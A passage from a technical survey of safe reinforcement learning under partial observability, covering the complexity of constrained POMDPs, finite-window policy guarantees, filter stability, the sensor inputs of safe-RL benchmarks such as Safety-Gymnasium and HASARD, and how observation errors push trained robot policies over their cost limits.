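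Memory can recover some of this loss. Two independent readings from the 80% sensor agree 68% of the time, and when they agree, they are wrong only about 6% of the time. A robot that remembers both readings can use a corridor on 80% of its runs within the same limit, and it earns 8.8 instead of 7. Longer histories help further, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

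### How hard the general problem is

Planning means computing the best policy from a known model. If the controller observes the full state, planning takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that planning is PSPACE-complete when the controller observes only part of the state. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit, and most complexity theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves them.

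The problem remains hard in the worst case even if we accept a simpler or slightly worse policy. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best policy with a short description is intractable, and that calculating the exact expected reward of a given one is also hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several variants of the problem, efficient algorithms probably cannot guarantee a reward within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best. These results concern reward alone, but adding a cost limit cannot make the general problem easier, because the general problem includes cases where the limit is too high to have any effect.

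Learning is harder still, because the controller doesn't know the model. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, constructed a problem like a combination lock. Each run has $H$ steps, with $K$ possible actions at each step, and only one sequence of actions is correct. A wrong action moves the controller from a good state to a bad one for the rest of the run, but both states produce the same observation. The only feedback is a reward of 0 or 1 at the end, which is 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$ after the correct sequence and $\tfrac12$ after any other.

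The learner therefore has to test each of the $K^H$ sequences separately and many times, which takes on the order of $K^H/\epsilon^2$ runs. With four actions, ten steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the constants in the proof give a minimum of about 1.5 million runs for a reliable answer. With twenty steps, the minimum is about 1.5 trillion.

A simulator that shows the learner the state makes this lock easy to solve. The learner can see after each action whether it led to the good state, so it finds each of the first nine actions in at most four tries. The resulting policy is a fixed sequence that needs no sensor. This is one reason to base value estimates on the true state during training.

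### What the worst case leaves open

Worst-case results show that no efficient algorithm can handle every POMDP, but a particular warehouse robot may not face a hard one. The lock is hard because its observations contain no information about the state, whereas most robots learn something about their surroundings at most steps. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, call instances like the lock pathological and define a large class of "weakly revealing" POMDPs that excludes them. In essence, when two beliefs about the state differ, the observation probabilities they imply must differ by at least a fixed fraction of that difference.

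In the two-corridor example, that fraction is $2q-1$, which is 0.8 for the 90% sensor, 0.6 for the 80% sensor and zero without a sensor. It is also zero for a lidar at a blind corner, since the scan is the same with or without a person there. A more general version of the condition includes observations from several later steps, so it can hold if driving on would reveal the person.

Liu and colleagues prove that a learner needs only polynomially many runs in weakly revealing problems. Their algorithm is still too slow to be practical, because it has to solve a hard planning problem. A polynomial number of runs can also be far too many on a real machine, where some runs end in collisions.

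The hardness results are about finding the best policy, but a safe policy may be easy to find. The robot can avoid the hazard by always taking the detour. An engineer can also estimate how often any single policy hits the hazard by running it in a simulator. If the true rate is 10%, 10,000 runs give an estimate with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, however hard it is to calculate the rate exactly. It is harder to find a policy that gets much more reward than the detour while staying within the safety limit.

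### A guarantee from short windows

In October 2026, Zaccaria and colleagues gave the first bounds on both lost reward and excess cost for a learner that has a finite amount of training and doesn't know the model. Their method uses only recent history. Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025) had analyzed this approach for reward without a cost limit in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*.

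A window consists of the last $l$ actions and the last $l+1$ observations. Zaccaria and colleagues treat each window as a state, which turns the CPOMDP into a CMDP with a finite number of states. They calculate a belief for each window as if the run had started at the beginning of the window, and use it to obtain the CMDP's rewards, costs and transitions. The policy chooses its action based only on the window.

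This works only if older events have little effect on the current belief. The condition is called filter stability. Take two histories $h$ and $h'$ with beliefs $b^h$ and $b^{h'}$, and add the same action $a$ and observation $o$ to both. For some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, the beliefs must move closer together:

$$\big\| b^{h,a,o} - b^{h',a,o} \big\|_{TV} \;\le\; (1-\kappa)\,\big\| b^{h} - b^{h'} \big\|_{TV}$$

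The subscript TV stands for total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities the two beliefs assign to any event. If $\kappa = 0.5$, each shared step at least halves this difference. After $l$ shared steps, the belief from the window differs from the belief from the full history by at most $(1-\kappa)^l$.

The effect on total cost follows in two steps. If costs lie between 0 and 1, an error of $(1-\kappa)^l$ in the belief changes the calculated cost of one step by at most $2(1-\kappa)^l$. It also changes the probabilities of the next observation, which can affect all later costs, and those add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Together these errors come to at most $2(1-\kappa)^l/(1-\gamma)$ per step. Adding them up over the discounted run contributes another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the total error is at most

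$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The same bound holds for reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest possible total cost is 10, so a bound above 10 adds no information. The table shows the bound for $\kappa = 0.5$ and the number of full-length windows for a robot with 5 possible observations and 4 actions.

| Window length $l$ | Error bound $\delta(l)$ | Number of windows |
|---|---|---|
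| 4 | 12.5 | 800,000 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 16 million |
| 10 | 0.20 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 15 | 0.006 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |

A table of action probabilities for $l = 10$ would take about 800 terabytes at four bytes per number. Each extra step halves the error bound but multiplies the number of windows by 20.

Because the window model can underestimate the true cost by up to $\delta(l)$, Zaccaria and colleagues train with a tightened limit of $d - \delta(l)$. Any policy that meets this limit in the window model also meets the original limit $d$ in the CPOMDP. Their experiments use $d = 0.692$. With $l = 10$, $\delta(l)$ is 0.195 and the tightened limit is 0.497. With $l = 5$, the tightened limit would be negative, and no policy could satisfy it.

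The tightened limit can also exclude the best policy. To bound the lost reward, the proof requires some policy with an expected cost at least $\xi$ below the original limit, where $\xi$ is greater than $2\delta(l)$. The best reward in the window model is then lower than the true best by at most

$$\delta(l) + \frac{2\,\delta(l)}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(\xi - 2\delta(l)\big)}$$

If $\xi = 0.5$ and the other values are as before, this is about 36 at $l = 10$, although no policy can earn more than 10. It falls to 0.26 at $l = 15$. So a window can be long enough to give a useful guarantee on cost but too short to give one on reward.

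### Training with windows

The training algorithm is a version of the multiplier method described earlier, called primal-dual because it updates the policy and the price $\lambda$ in turn. In each round $k$, it estimates the value $Q_k(g,a)$ of taking action $a$ in window $g$, with cost priced at $\lambda$, and makes actions with higher values more likely:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid g) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid g)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, Q_k(g,a)\big)$$

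where $\eta$ is a small step size. It then updates $\lambda$ in the usual way, using the tightened limit and a fixed maximum for $\lambda$.

Zaccaria and colleagues prove bounds on the lost reward and the excess cost, both averaged over the policies from $K$ rounds of training. The bounds include the window error, the error in the estimated values and a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. Tightening the cost limit removes the window error from the bound on cost, but the other two terms remain. With $\gamma = 0.9$, four actions and perfect value estimates, the $1/\sqrt{K}$ term allows an average excess cost of about 3.6 after 10,000 rounds, about five times the limit of 0.692.

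The average can also meet the limit when some of the policies break it. In the two-corridor example with the 80% sensor, suppose training alternates between a policy that always trusts the sensor, with a cost of 0.2, and one that always takes the detour, with a cost of zero. The average cost is exactly the limit of 0.1, so the average excess is zero. An engineer who keeps only the last policy may deploy the one with a cost of 0.2.

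One remedy is to save all the policies and pick one at random for each run, which is how the experiments measured performance. The expected cost is then the average that the theorem bounds, although some runs use policies that break the limit. Zaccaria and colleagues leave to future work guarantees that apply to every policy during training or to the final policy. Checking individual actions requires other tools, such as shields.

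The theorem also assumes that the deployed sensors behave as they did in training. A similar argument shows what happens if they don't. Suppose that, in every state, the probabilities of the real observations differ from the simulated ones by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation. One can then pair simulated and real runs so that they first diverge at any given step with probability at most $\epsilon$. After diverging at step $t$, their costs can differ by at most $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. Adding up over all steps gives

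$$\big|J_c^{\text{real}} - J_c^{\text{sim}}\big| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, if one reading in a thousand differs, the total cost could rise by as much as 0.1. If one in ten differs, the bound is useless. The two-corridor example has a single decision, so the bound there is $\epsilon$. The drop from 90% to 80% accuracy gives an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, and the cost rises by exactly 0.1.

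### The gridworld test

Zaccaria and colleagues tested the algorithm on the 7-by-7 grid described earlier, where the agent receives labels such as "near-hazard" instead of its position. A move goes as intended 70% of the time and is otherwise random, and a label is correct 90% of the time and otherwise random. The main experiment used exact value estimates, so the remaining errors came from the short windows and the finite number of rounds. The researchers did not tighten the limit because doing so requires $\kappa$, which was unknown.

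After 10,000 rounds, longer windows gave better results on both measures:

| Window length $l$ | Average reward | Average cost above the 0.692 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 1.885 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 3.175 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.237 |

For comparison, a planner with the exact model and the full belief over all 49 cells earned a reward of 3.426 at a cost of 0.684. The longest window reached 97% of that reward, but its cost was 34% above the limit. As in the two-corridor example, the violation is hard to detect from the reward alone.

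With the state visible, the best policy within the same limit achieves a reward of 4.162, so hiding the state reduces the reward by about 18%. The planner's policy is also more cautious without the state. From some unsafe cells it heads for the edge of the grid, whereas the policy with full information uses the central corridor.

In further runs with $l = 3$, the researchers lowered the training limit in steps from 0.692 to 0.336. The true cost fell, as the theory predicts, and so did the reward. They also tried the theorem's step sizes, which make the policy updates hundreds to thousands of times smaller. This reduced the excess cost further, but the reward improved much more slowly. Replacing the exact values with estimates from sampled runs generally worsened both reward and cost.

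The grid doesn't satisfy the filter-stability condition as stated above. At the start, the agent is certain that it's in the middle of the left edge. After a long series of "goal" labels, it would be almost certain that it's at the goal on the opposite side. One more move changes its position by at most one cell, so these two beliefs remain almost completely different whatever the next label is, and no positive $\kappa$ satisfies the condition. The researchers note that a weaker condition over several steps would also be enough, but they didn't check it for the grid. The experiment is therefore evidence that longer windows help in practice, but it doesn't test the numerical bound.

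### When filter stability holds

Old information becomes irrelevant if the world changes enough. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a condition for this that engineers can check. Every action must lead from any state to every other state with probability at least $\alpha$, and every state must produce each observation with probability at least $\beta$. With $S$ states, this gives $\kappa = S\alpha\beta$.

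The result can be very pessimistic. In the paper's test problem, a hidden state with two values switches with probability 0.05 per step, and a probe reads it correctly 97.5% of the time, so $\kappa = 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.025 = 0.0025$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the window would then need about 2,760 steps to bring $\delta(l)$ down to 0.2. The simulation used windows of only one to five steps, and the achievable reward rose with each added step. The condition also excludes a perfect sensor, because a sensor that never gives a wrong reading has $\beta = 0$, even though a robot that sees the full state needs no memory.

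Requiring every reading to bring beliefs closer together is also stricter than necessary. Suppose two robots use the noisy lidar from earlier, with 90% detection and 2% false alarms, and start with beliefs of 1% and 10% that someone is there. A detection raises those beliefs to 31% and 83%, so the gap grows from 9 to 52 percentage points. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires only that histories with the same last $l$ steps lead to beliefs within $(1-\kappa)^l$ of each other, which is all the derivation of $\delta(l)$ needs.

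Huang and colleagues also replace the table of values with a neural network, which could make longer windows practical. Their guarantee covers reward but not a cost limit. They list applications, including robot localization, for which other researchers have verified filter stability. A moving robot keeps passing new landmarks, so an old error in its estimated position has little effect. But it may get no later evidence about a hazard it saw once.

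### A hazard seen once and then hidden

Suppose the robot reads the 90% sensor at the warehouse entrance and reaches the two corridors 20 steps later, with no further information about the hazard. Two histories that differ only in this reading lead to beliefs of 90% and 10% that the hazard is on the left. This difference of 0.8 never shrinks if the hazard stays where it is, so $\kappa$ is zero. A window shorter than 20 steps no longer contains the reading when the robot has to choose. Unless its earlier actions preserve the information, the robot can earn at most 5.2, the same as without a sensor.

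Forgetting matters much less if the hazard moves. If it switches corridors with 5% probability at each step, the difference between the beliefs shrinks by 10% per step and is about 0.1 on arrival. By then the old reading is right only 55% of the time, and remembering it would raise the best reward from 5.2 to about 5.3. So filter stability is a reasonable assumption for people walking through an aisle, but not for a hole in the floor or a parked forklift.

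A policy that forgets earlier observations can still meet a limit on expected cost. Suppose a person is kneeling in a side aisle on 5% of runs, and the robot always sees them from the entrance, 20 steps before it passes the aisle. As in the blind-corner example, full speed causes 0.02 collisions per run. If the limit is 0.02, a short-window policy can drive past at full speed every time and still meet it, even though the robot had already seen every person it hits. A robot that remembered the sighting could slow down on just those 5% of runs and hit nobody.

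Researchers study this kind of memory with the T-maze, in which a cue at the start shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) uses a corridor of length ten, with four possible observations and four actions. The agent needs to remember only one bit, but a window of ten steps has about 4.4 trillion possible values, most of which never occur.

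Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, use a running average of all past observations instead of a window:

$$z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,y_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the latest observation vector, and $\lambda$ sets how slowly old observations fade (this $\lambda$ is not the one that weights cost). The cue becomes fainter along the corridor but never disappears. Eberhard and colleagues prove that the complexity of the value functions the agent must learn from grows exponentially with corridor length for windows, but only polynomially for these averages. In their simulations, agents with the running average did better than agents with windows when the corridor was long. Neither the proof nor the simulations include a cost limit, and a faint cue may be hard to distinguish if later observations are noisy.

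If the designer knows what the robot must remember, it is simpler to store it explicitly. A bit that records "person seen in the side aisle" only doubles the number of windows and lets even a very short window work in the example above. However, the designer has to anticipate the hazard and decide when the robot may clear the bit.

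## What safe reinforcement learning benchmarks let the agent observe

The mathematical results apply to a given sensor, but benchmark builders have to choose one. A benchmark is a shared set of simulated tasks on which researchers compare algorithms, and its inputs determine how much hidden state an algorithm must cope with to score well. In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a widely used benchmark for learning under a cost limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended it with more robots and tasks, and compared 16 algorithms across 54 environments.

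### A navigation task and its inputs

In the Goal task, a small robot drives across a flat arena toward a circle. It earns reward for getting closer, and when it arrives, the circle moves to a new random place. The arena contains hazards, areas of floor that add 1 to the total cost for each step the robot spends in them. It also contains vases, fragile objects that add to the cost only at the harder level. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and the usual limit on total cost is 25. The layout changes from run to run, so the robot cannot memorize a map.

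The simplest robot receives 60 numbers at each step. Twelve come from an accelerometer, a gyroscope, a magnetometer and a velocimeter. The velocimeter returns the exact velocity of the body, which a real robot would have to estimate. The other 48 numbers come from three lidars, one each for the goal, the hazards and the vases. Each lidar returns 16 values, each covering a sector of 22.5 degrees.

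Safety-Gymnasium's lidars are "pseudo-lidars" by default. According to *Objects*, a page of the benchmark's documentation, the program loops over all objects of one class, checks whether each is in range, and fills in the value for the matching direction. It doesn't trace rays, so nothing can block the view. If the person and the shelving at the blind corner were Safety-Gymnasium objects, the lidar for people would detect the person through the shelves. One reading would change the robot's 5% belief that someone is there to 0 or 100%, so the robot wouldn't need to slow down at empty corners.

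Safety-Gymnasium's simulated lidar also reports each class of object separately, so the robot can't mistake one class for another. A real lidar returns distances to surfaces, and software must then work out which surfaces belong to a person and which to a box. The simulated robot can also detect hazards at a distance, even though they are patches of floor with nothing for a real laser pulse to hit.

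Users can switch to a "natural lidar", which casts rays through the MuJoCo scene and returns the distance to whatever they hit. According to the documentation, this "will be significantly more difficult". It is still easier than using a real lidar because each natural lidar also responds to only one class of object, so a vase can hide another vase but not the goal.

The designers point out that all observations in the navigation tasks are local, with no global information about the arena, which they reasonably consider closer to what real robots observe. Objects out of range are missing from the readings, and a single reading doesn't show the speed of a "gremlin" (a moving obstacle in some of the tasks). Strictly speaking, these tasks are therefore partially observable, even though Ji and colleagues describe them with the fully observed CMDP model. The main things the default inputs leave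 out are occlusion and recognition errors, two common reasons why a real robot fails to detect a person.

Pseudo-lidar also records only the centers of objects, not their shapes, which a real lidar would detect. A cube with 20 cm sides extends 10 cm from its center toward a face but 14 cm toward an edge, and the reading is the same whichever way the cube is turned. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, found this unacceptable for their purposes. They trained one policy to propose actions and a second, the safety editor, to adjust them, and they allowed only one violation per 2,000 steps, which is one-fiftieth of the usual limit, or half a violation per run.

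Yu and colleagues replaced the 16-value pseudo-lidar with a 64-value natural lidar. At a distance of 2 m, each value then covers about 0.2 m instead of 0.8 m. They argue that a robot with blind spots cannot be expected to avoid touching objects altogether. A limit of 25 allows occasional contact that could not be foreseen from the objects' centers alone, but a limit of 0.5 does not. The more realistic sensor can therefore be necessary for a strict limit even when it is harder to learn from.

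### The case for simple observations

Simple observations isolate the problem of obeying a cost limit. If an algorithm receives the direction and distance of every nearby hazard and still breaks the limit, poor perception is unlikely to be the reason. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) went further and included a planner that used the simulator itself as its model. The planner still struggled to stay safe in a task with moving obstacles. It looked only 15 steps ahead and had no critic to estimate later costs, and better sensors would not have fixed either limitation.

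Standard inputs also make runs comparable. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, every algorithm had the same 64-value lidar, and two established algorithms missed the violation target on all 12 Safety Gym tasks. Small inputs also take little compute to process, so the researchers could repeat each experiment with nine random seeds.

The comparison holds only among algorithms that receive the same inputs, however, and researchers often change them.

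### How researchers changed the inputs

In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to predict how the robot would move, and planned with those predictions. They removed sensor channels that they considered noisy and unstable, such as the vertical axis of the accelerometer. They also replaced the pseudo-lidar with the relative coordinates of the objects, because coordinates are easier for a network to learn to predict.

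One planner scored each plan by the worst of several predictions. In the first 10,000 steps of the easier Goal task, it violated the constraint 16 times, compared with 184 times for a planner that subtracted a penalty for violations from the reward. Both planners used the same learned models and inputs, so the inputs cannot explain the difference.

The result is weaker evidence about a robot that has to find the objects itself. Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that their simulated training could prepare a policy for a real delivery robot, because the policy's inputs come from sensor information. This is plausible for the gyroscope, but a list of object coordinates is what a perfect detector would produce. A real detector misses some objects and reports others that aren't there. A real robot might also have to use the noisy channels that the researchers removed.

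SafeDreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts future observations, rewards and costs, and uses it to plan or to train a policy. In the camera tasks, Huang, Ji and colleagues gave the planning algorithms a front and a rear view, which provided more information than the original Safety Gym set-up. In the tasks without cameras, they followed Liu, Zhou and colleagues in altering the state features to make the model easier to learn. They also lowered the cost limit from 25 to 2.

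A rear camera can improve safety. A robot with memory can avoid backing into a vase it just passed, but it can't remember a gremlin that approaches from behind and has never been in view. All the algorithms in the SafeDreamer experiments used identical settings, so we can trust the finding that SafeDreamer had 94.3% lower cost than LAMBDA, an earlier camera-based method, at similar reward. But we can't fairly compare SafeDreamer's cost with one from another paper whose robot had only a front camera, even if the task has the same name.

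### Camera-based tasks

An agent that relies on a camera can't see what is behind a pillar, and it has to learn what a hazard looks like. Safe SLAC (Hogewind et al., 2022) was an early attempt to obey a cost limit using camera images. It compresses past images and actions into a short list of numbers called a latent state. After each step, a network updates the latent state with the new image and the last action, so the latent state serves as a learned, approximate substitute for a belief.

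The network learns a latent state from which it can predict the next image, the reward and the cost. Predicting the cost matters because a hazard covering a few pixels adds little to the image prediction error, so a network trained only on images might leave it out. The cost critic described earlier takes this latent state as input.

The policy can use either the latent state or a short window of recent images and actions. Hogewind and colleagues found that the latent state worked better in their setting, which suggests why practical systems rarely use short windows with images. This result is consistent with the guarantees for short windows, which apply to small problems with tables of values.

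Safe SLAC performed about as well as LAMBDA, which trains on the worst cost predicted by several versions of its model. Hogewind and colleagues criticized LAMBDA's approach as too cautious because it left part of the allowed cost unused and could reduce reward. Under the stricter limit of 2, however, Huang, Ji and colleagues found that Safe SLAC's cost stopped improving at some point, which they attribute to inaccuracies in its model. They also found a link between perception and safety in SafeDreamer, whose cost failed to fall when they stopped training its model to reconstruct the camera images.

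*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) is a benchmark in which every task uses a first-person camera. It runs on the engine of the 1993 video game Doom and has six tasks, each with three difficulty levels. In one task, the agent climbs down into a cave and incurs a cost for injuries from falls. In another, it fires rockets at distant moving targets and must not harm neutral characters nearby. Rockets take time to arrive, so the agent has to predict where the targets and neutral characters will be, but a single image doesn't show how they are moving.

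The agent receives a color image of 160 by 120 pixels with a 90-degree horizontal field of view, so three-quarters of its surroundings are out of sight at any moment. A run lasts up to 2,100 steps, or 60 seconds of game time. The engine can simulate up to 50,000 steps per second on standard hardware, which makes training on images practical. The designers formulated the tasks as constrained partially observable Markov decision processes (CPOMDPs) and ensured that an agent can always avoid the costs.

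In the weapon-collecting task, the whole map is visible at the first level. At the second, obstacles block the agent's view of the weapons and of the zone where it must deliver them. The second level also adds raised surfaces that require jumping and textures that make the weapons harder to recognize, so comparing scores between the levels can't isolate the effect of hiding part of the state.

Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that HASARD lacks visual fidelity and accurate physics. A display at the bottom of each image shows the agent's health and ammunition. In the cave task, where the cost comes from fall damage, the agent can therefore see the damage from a fall, while a real robot may not detect its own collisions. The camera shows only part of the scene, but without dirt, glare or delay.

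### Why a reward-maximizing policy sits on its limit

Benchmarks normally test an agent with the same kind of sensor it trained with. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) points out that Safety-Gymnasium and SafeDreamer both assume identical training and evaluation environments. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) had already examined what happens when this assumption fails. They changed the observations after training but did not change the simulated world or the policy.

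They first prove that the best policy under a cost limit $d$ often has an expected cost of exactly $d$. Suppose it had a lower cost, $J_c^*$. Suppose too that some other policy earns more reward but breaks the limit, with cost $J_c'$. Before each run, the controller could then toss a weighted coin and use the riskier policy with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{d - J_c^*}{J_c' - J_c^*}$$

This mixture has an average cost of exactly $d$ and a higher average reward than the supposedly best policy, which is a contradiction.

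For the robot at the blind corner, $\alpha$ is one half, which gives the earlier policy of going at full speed on a random half of its runs.

The proof requires that some policy earn more reward by breaking the limit, since otherwise the limit has no effect. The controller must also be able to toss the coin at the start and remember the result. Without the coin, the robot that can only creep or go at full speed would do best to creep on every run, and its cost would be zero. Liu, Guo and colleagues note that the coin is unnecessary in most environments, where ordinary policies can adjust their cost gradually, for example by driving a little faster. The lemma applies to the true optimum and the average over many runs, so a policy from an actual training run may have a lower cost.

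When the conditions hold, the best policy's expected cost equals the limit, so a sensor error that raises that cost even slightly breaks the limit. An error that raises the policy's reward also breaks the limit, because no policy within the limit has a higher reward than the best one. Operators are unlikely to notice a violation that comes with higher reward, since they usually set alarms for poor performance. For example, an alarm for late deliveries would not detect a robot that arrives early because it misjudges its speed.

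### Worst-case errors

Liu, Guo and colleagues tested trained policies on six simulated tasks. In one, Car-Run, a car earns reward for driving quickly between two boundary lines. It incurs a cost at each step on which it crosses a line or exceeds a speed limit. A run has 200 steps, and the cost limit is 5. After training with the multiplier method, the car had a reward of 561 and a cost of 0.16.

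The researchers then allowed each number in the observation to be wrong by up to 0.05. At every step, a program with full access to the policy chose the error it predicted would do the most damage. Cost rose to about 184 and reward to 625. The result was almost the same whether the program aimed for high cost or high reward, as we would expect from the argument about alarms.

A cost of 184 means that the car was in violation at nearly every step, but the violations may have been mild, because driving slightly above the speed limit adds as much cost per step as driving at twice the limit. Reward measures progress, so an 11% higher reward suggests that the car drove about 11% faster. The size of 0.05 is also hard to interpret physically, because it applies equally to every number in the observation, whatever that number measures.

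This result probably arose because the trained car drove just below the speed limit. Its cost was then almost zero, but a small increase in speed put it in violation at nearly every step. Low cost in normal operation therefore doesn't prove a safety margin. The lemma about the cost limit doesn't explain the result, because the car's cost was far below its limit of 5.

Errors chosen to *reduce* reward lowered the car's reward to 497 and its cost to zero. An engineer who tested robustness by searching for the errors that reduce reward most, as is common in ordinary reinforcement learning, would have concluded that this policy was safe.

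To make policies more robust, the researchers trained them on observations containing chosen errors and gradually increased the size of the errors. The table gives average costs per run, and the cost limit is 5 in every task. "Chosen errors" are those from whichever of four selection methods caused the highest cost. The robust policies were trained against errors that maximize reward. The last column compares their reward without errors to that of the ordinary policies. Errors were at most 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the drones and the four-legged "ants".

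| Task | No errors | Random errors | Chosen errors | Robust policy, chosen errors | Robust policy, change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184 | 0.04 | −11% |
| Drone-Run | 0 | 20.5 | 79 | 6.6 | −35% |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 121 | 1.6 | −15% |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 89 | 2.2 | −39% |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42 | 12.3 | −49% |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 81 | 5.7 | −34% |

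Robust training reduced the damage in every task, and in Car-Run it held cost near zero. But three of the six robust policies still exceeded the limit under at least one kind of chosen error, and all of them earned less reward even when the sensors worked perfectly. Whether robust training is worth the lost reward depends on how likely the errors are.

The size of the effect also depends on the algorithm. In Car-Run, chosen errors raised the cost of two other algorithms, FOCOPS and CVPO, to about 27 and 23, which is several times the limit but far below 184.

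Liu, Guo and colleagues also bound the damage from a single wrong observation. Let $L$ measure how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with its input, let $\epsilon$ be the largest error, and let $p_s$ be the highest probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step. If one step costs at most 1, the expected total cost rises by at most

$$2L\epsilon\left(p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

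With the discount factor of 0.995 from the experiments, $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound is about 20, which is too loose to certify anything. It still shows that a policy is less vulnerable if its actions change gradually with its observations and if it stays away from states where one wrong action causes harm.

### Random errors and persistent faults

The appendix to the same study also tests random errors, which may represent ordinary faults, such as a dusty lidar, better than worst-case errors do. These errors were drawn independently at each step from the same range. As the table shows, they alone pushed cost over the limit in four of the six tasks. In Car-Run, they raised cost to 16.7, more than three times the limit but only about a tenth of the worst case. Reward fell by 1.5%, which would be hard to notice.

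Training with random errors gave little protection against deliberately chosen ones. A Car-Run policy trained this way had a cost of only 1.0 under random errors, but chosen errors raised its cost to 184. A good result with random errors therefore doesn't replace testing with other kinds of errors.

A persistent sensor fault can be as harmful as the worst case or cause no violations at all, depending on which direction it happens to push. Suppose a car always keeps its measured speed 0.02 m/s below the limit. If a fault makes the speed sensor read 0.05 m/s too low, the car drives 0.03 m/s too fast at every step, and a 200-step run accumulates a cost of 200. If the sensor reads 0.05 m/s too high, the car drives 0.07 m/s below the limit and the cost is zero. With independent errors of the same size, the car's inertia would smooth out much of the effect, but it can't smooth out a constant fault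 that always pushes in the same direction.

Researchers have tested such faults much less often. *MEMBOT* (2025), which presents a controller for robots with intermittent sensors, notes that most earlier work assumes a steady stream of observations or adds synthetic noise. Few studies model outages that last for several steps. MEMBOT uses one network to maintain a learned belief through the gaps and another to pick actions from that belief. This should help when the hidden part of the world changes predictably, but memory can't reveal that a person walked in during the outage.

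*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* comes closer to safe reinforcement learning. It tests corrupted sensors in Safety-Gymnasium, with SafeDreamer as a baseline, and in the driving simulator CARLA, where up to five sensors can fail during a task involving a stop sign. The agent decides which sensors to reject based on surprise, meaning how badly a reading disagrees with its world model's prediction.

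These experiments assume that at least one sensor always works, which is optimistic because heavy rain or a power fault can affect every sensor on a vehicle. A surprising reading can also be correct, as when a person steps out from behind a shelf, and the agent must not reject the sensor that detected them.

Injecting a realistic fault is difficult. *Alpha* (2026), a study of a simulated robot arm controlled by a language model, tests the controller with an outdated view of the scene. The researchers specified delays of about 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds, but the simulation had run for only 0.5 seconds when the controller requested its view. No older view existed, so the actual delay was 0.5 seconds in all three conditions. The researchers discovered and reported this. Otherwise, a reader could have taken equal results across the three conditions as evidence that longer delays do no extra harm.

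Simulation is good at showing cause and effect. Liu, Guo and colleagues kept the policy and the random seeds fixed and changed only the observations, so the observation errors must have caused the rise in cost. No real road test offers that much control. But a simulator cannot show how often such errors occur in deployment, and the average cost there depends on their frequency as much as on the damage they do.

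In Car-Run, suppose that a fraction $p$ of runs has sensor errors and the rest have none. If the errors are as harmful as the chosen ones, the average cost is

$$0.16\,(1-p) + 184\,p$$

This exceeds the limit of 5 once $p$ is above about 2.6%. If the errors are only as harmful as the random ones, the car can tolerate them on up to about 29% of its runs. An engineer can calculate both thresholds from simulation alone, but needs records from real sensors to find out which kind of error occurs and what $p$ is.

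## Experiments that train with simulator state

A policy that will run on sensors can benefit from the simulator's exact state during training, as long as the finished policy works without it. Researchers give the state to a critic, to a teacher that a student copies, or to a world model. This can change how quickly and how well the policy learns to allow for what the deployed sensors miss, but it doesn't increase what those sensors can measure.

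### Critics that see the state

In actor-critic training, the policy (the actor) acts in the simulator while a critic learns to predict the total discounted reward still to come. After each step, the training program compares the critic's prediction with the outcome:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) - V(h_t, s_t)$$

If $\delta_t$ is positive, the step went better than predicted, and the program makes that action more likely. Under a cost limit, a second critic predicts cost. The policy chooses actions from the history $h_t$ alone, so engineers can discard both critics and the state $s_t$ at deployment.

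The critic above uses both the history and the state. An earlier version used only the state. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) showed that this is a mistake, because the state determines what the world will do next, but the robot's next action depends on what it has observed. The value of a state alone is in general not well defined, since the same state can follow histories of any length.

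Suppose the robot with two corridors can first drive to a window and see which one contains the hazard. Its expected cost at the fork is 0 if it has looked and 0.5 if it has to guess. The state at the fork is the same either way, so if the robot looks on half of its training runs, a state-only critic predicts a cost of 0.25 in both cases, and the trip to the window appears not to reduce the cost. A critic that also receives the history can predict 0 and 0.5, so the robot can learn that looking is worthwhile.

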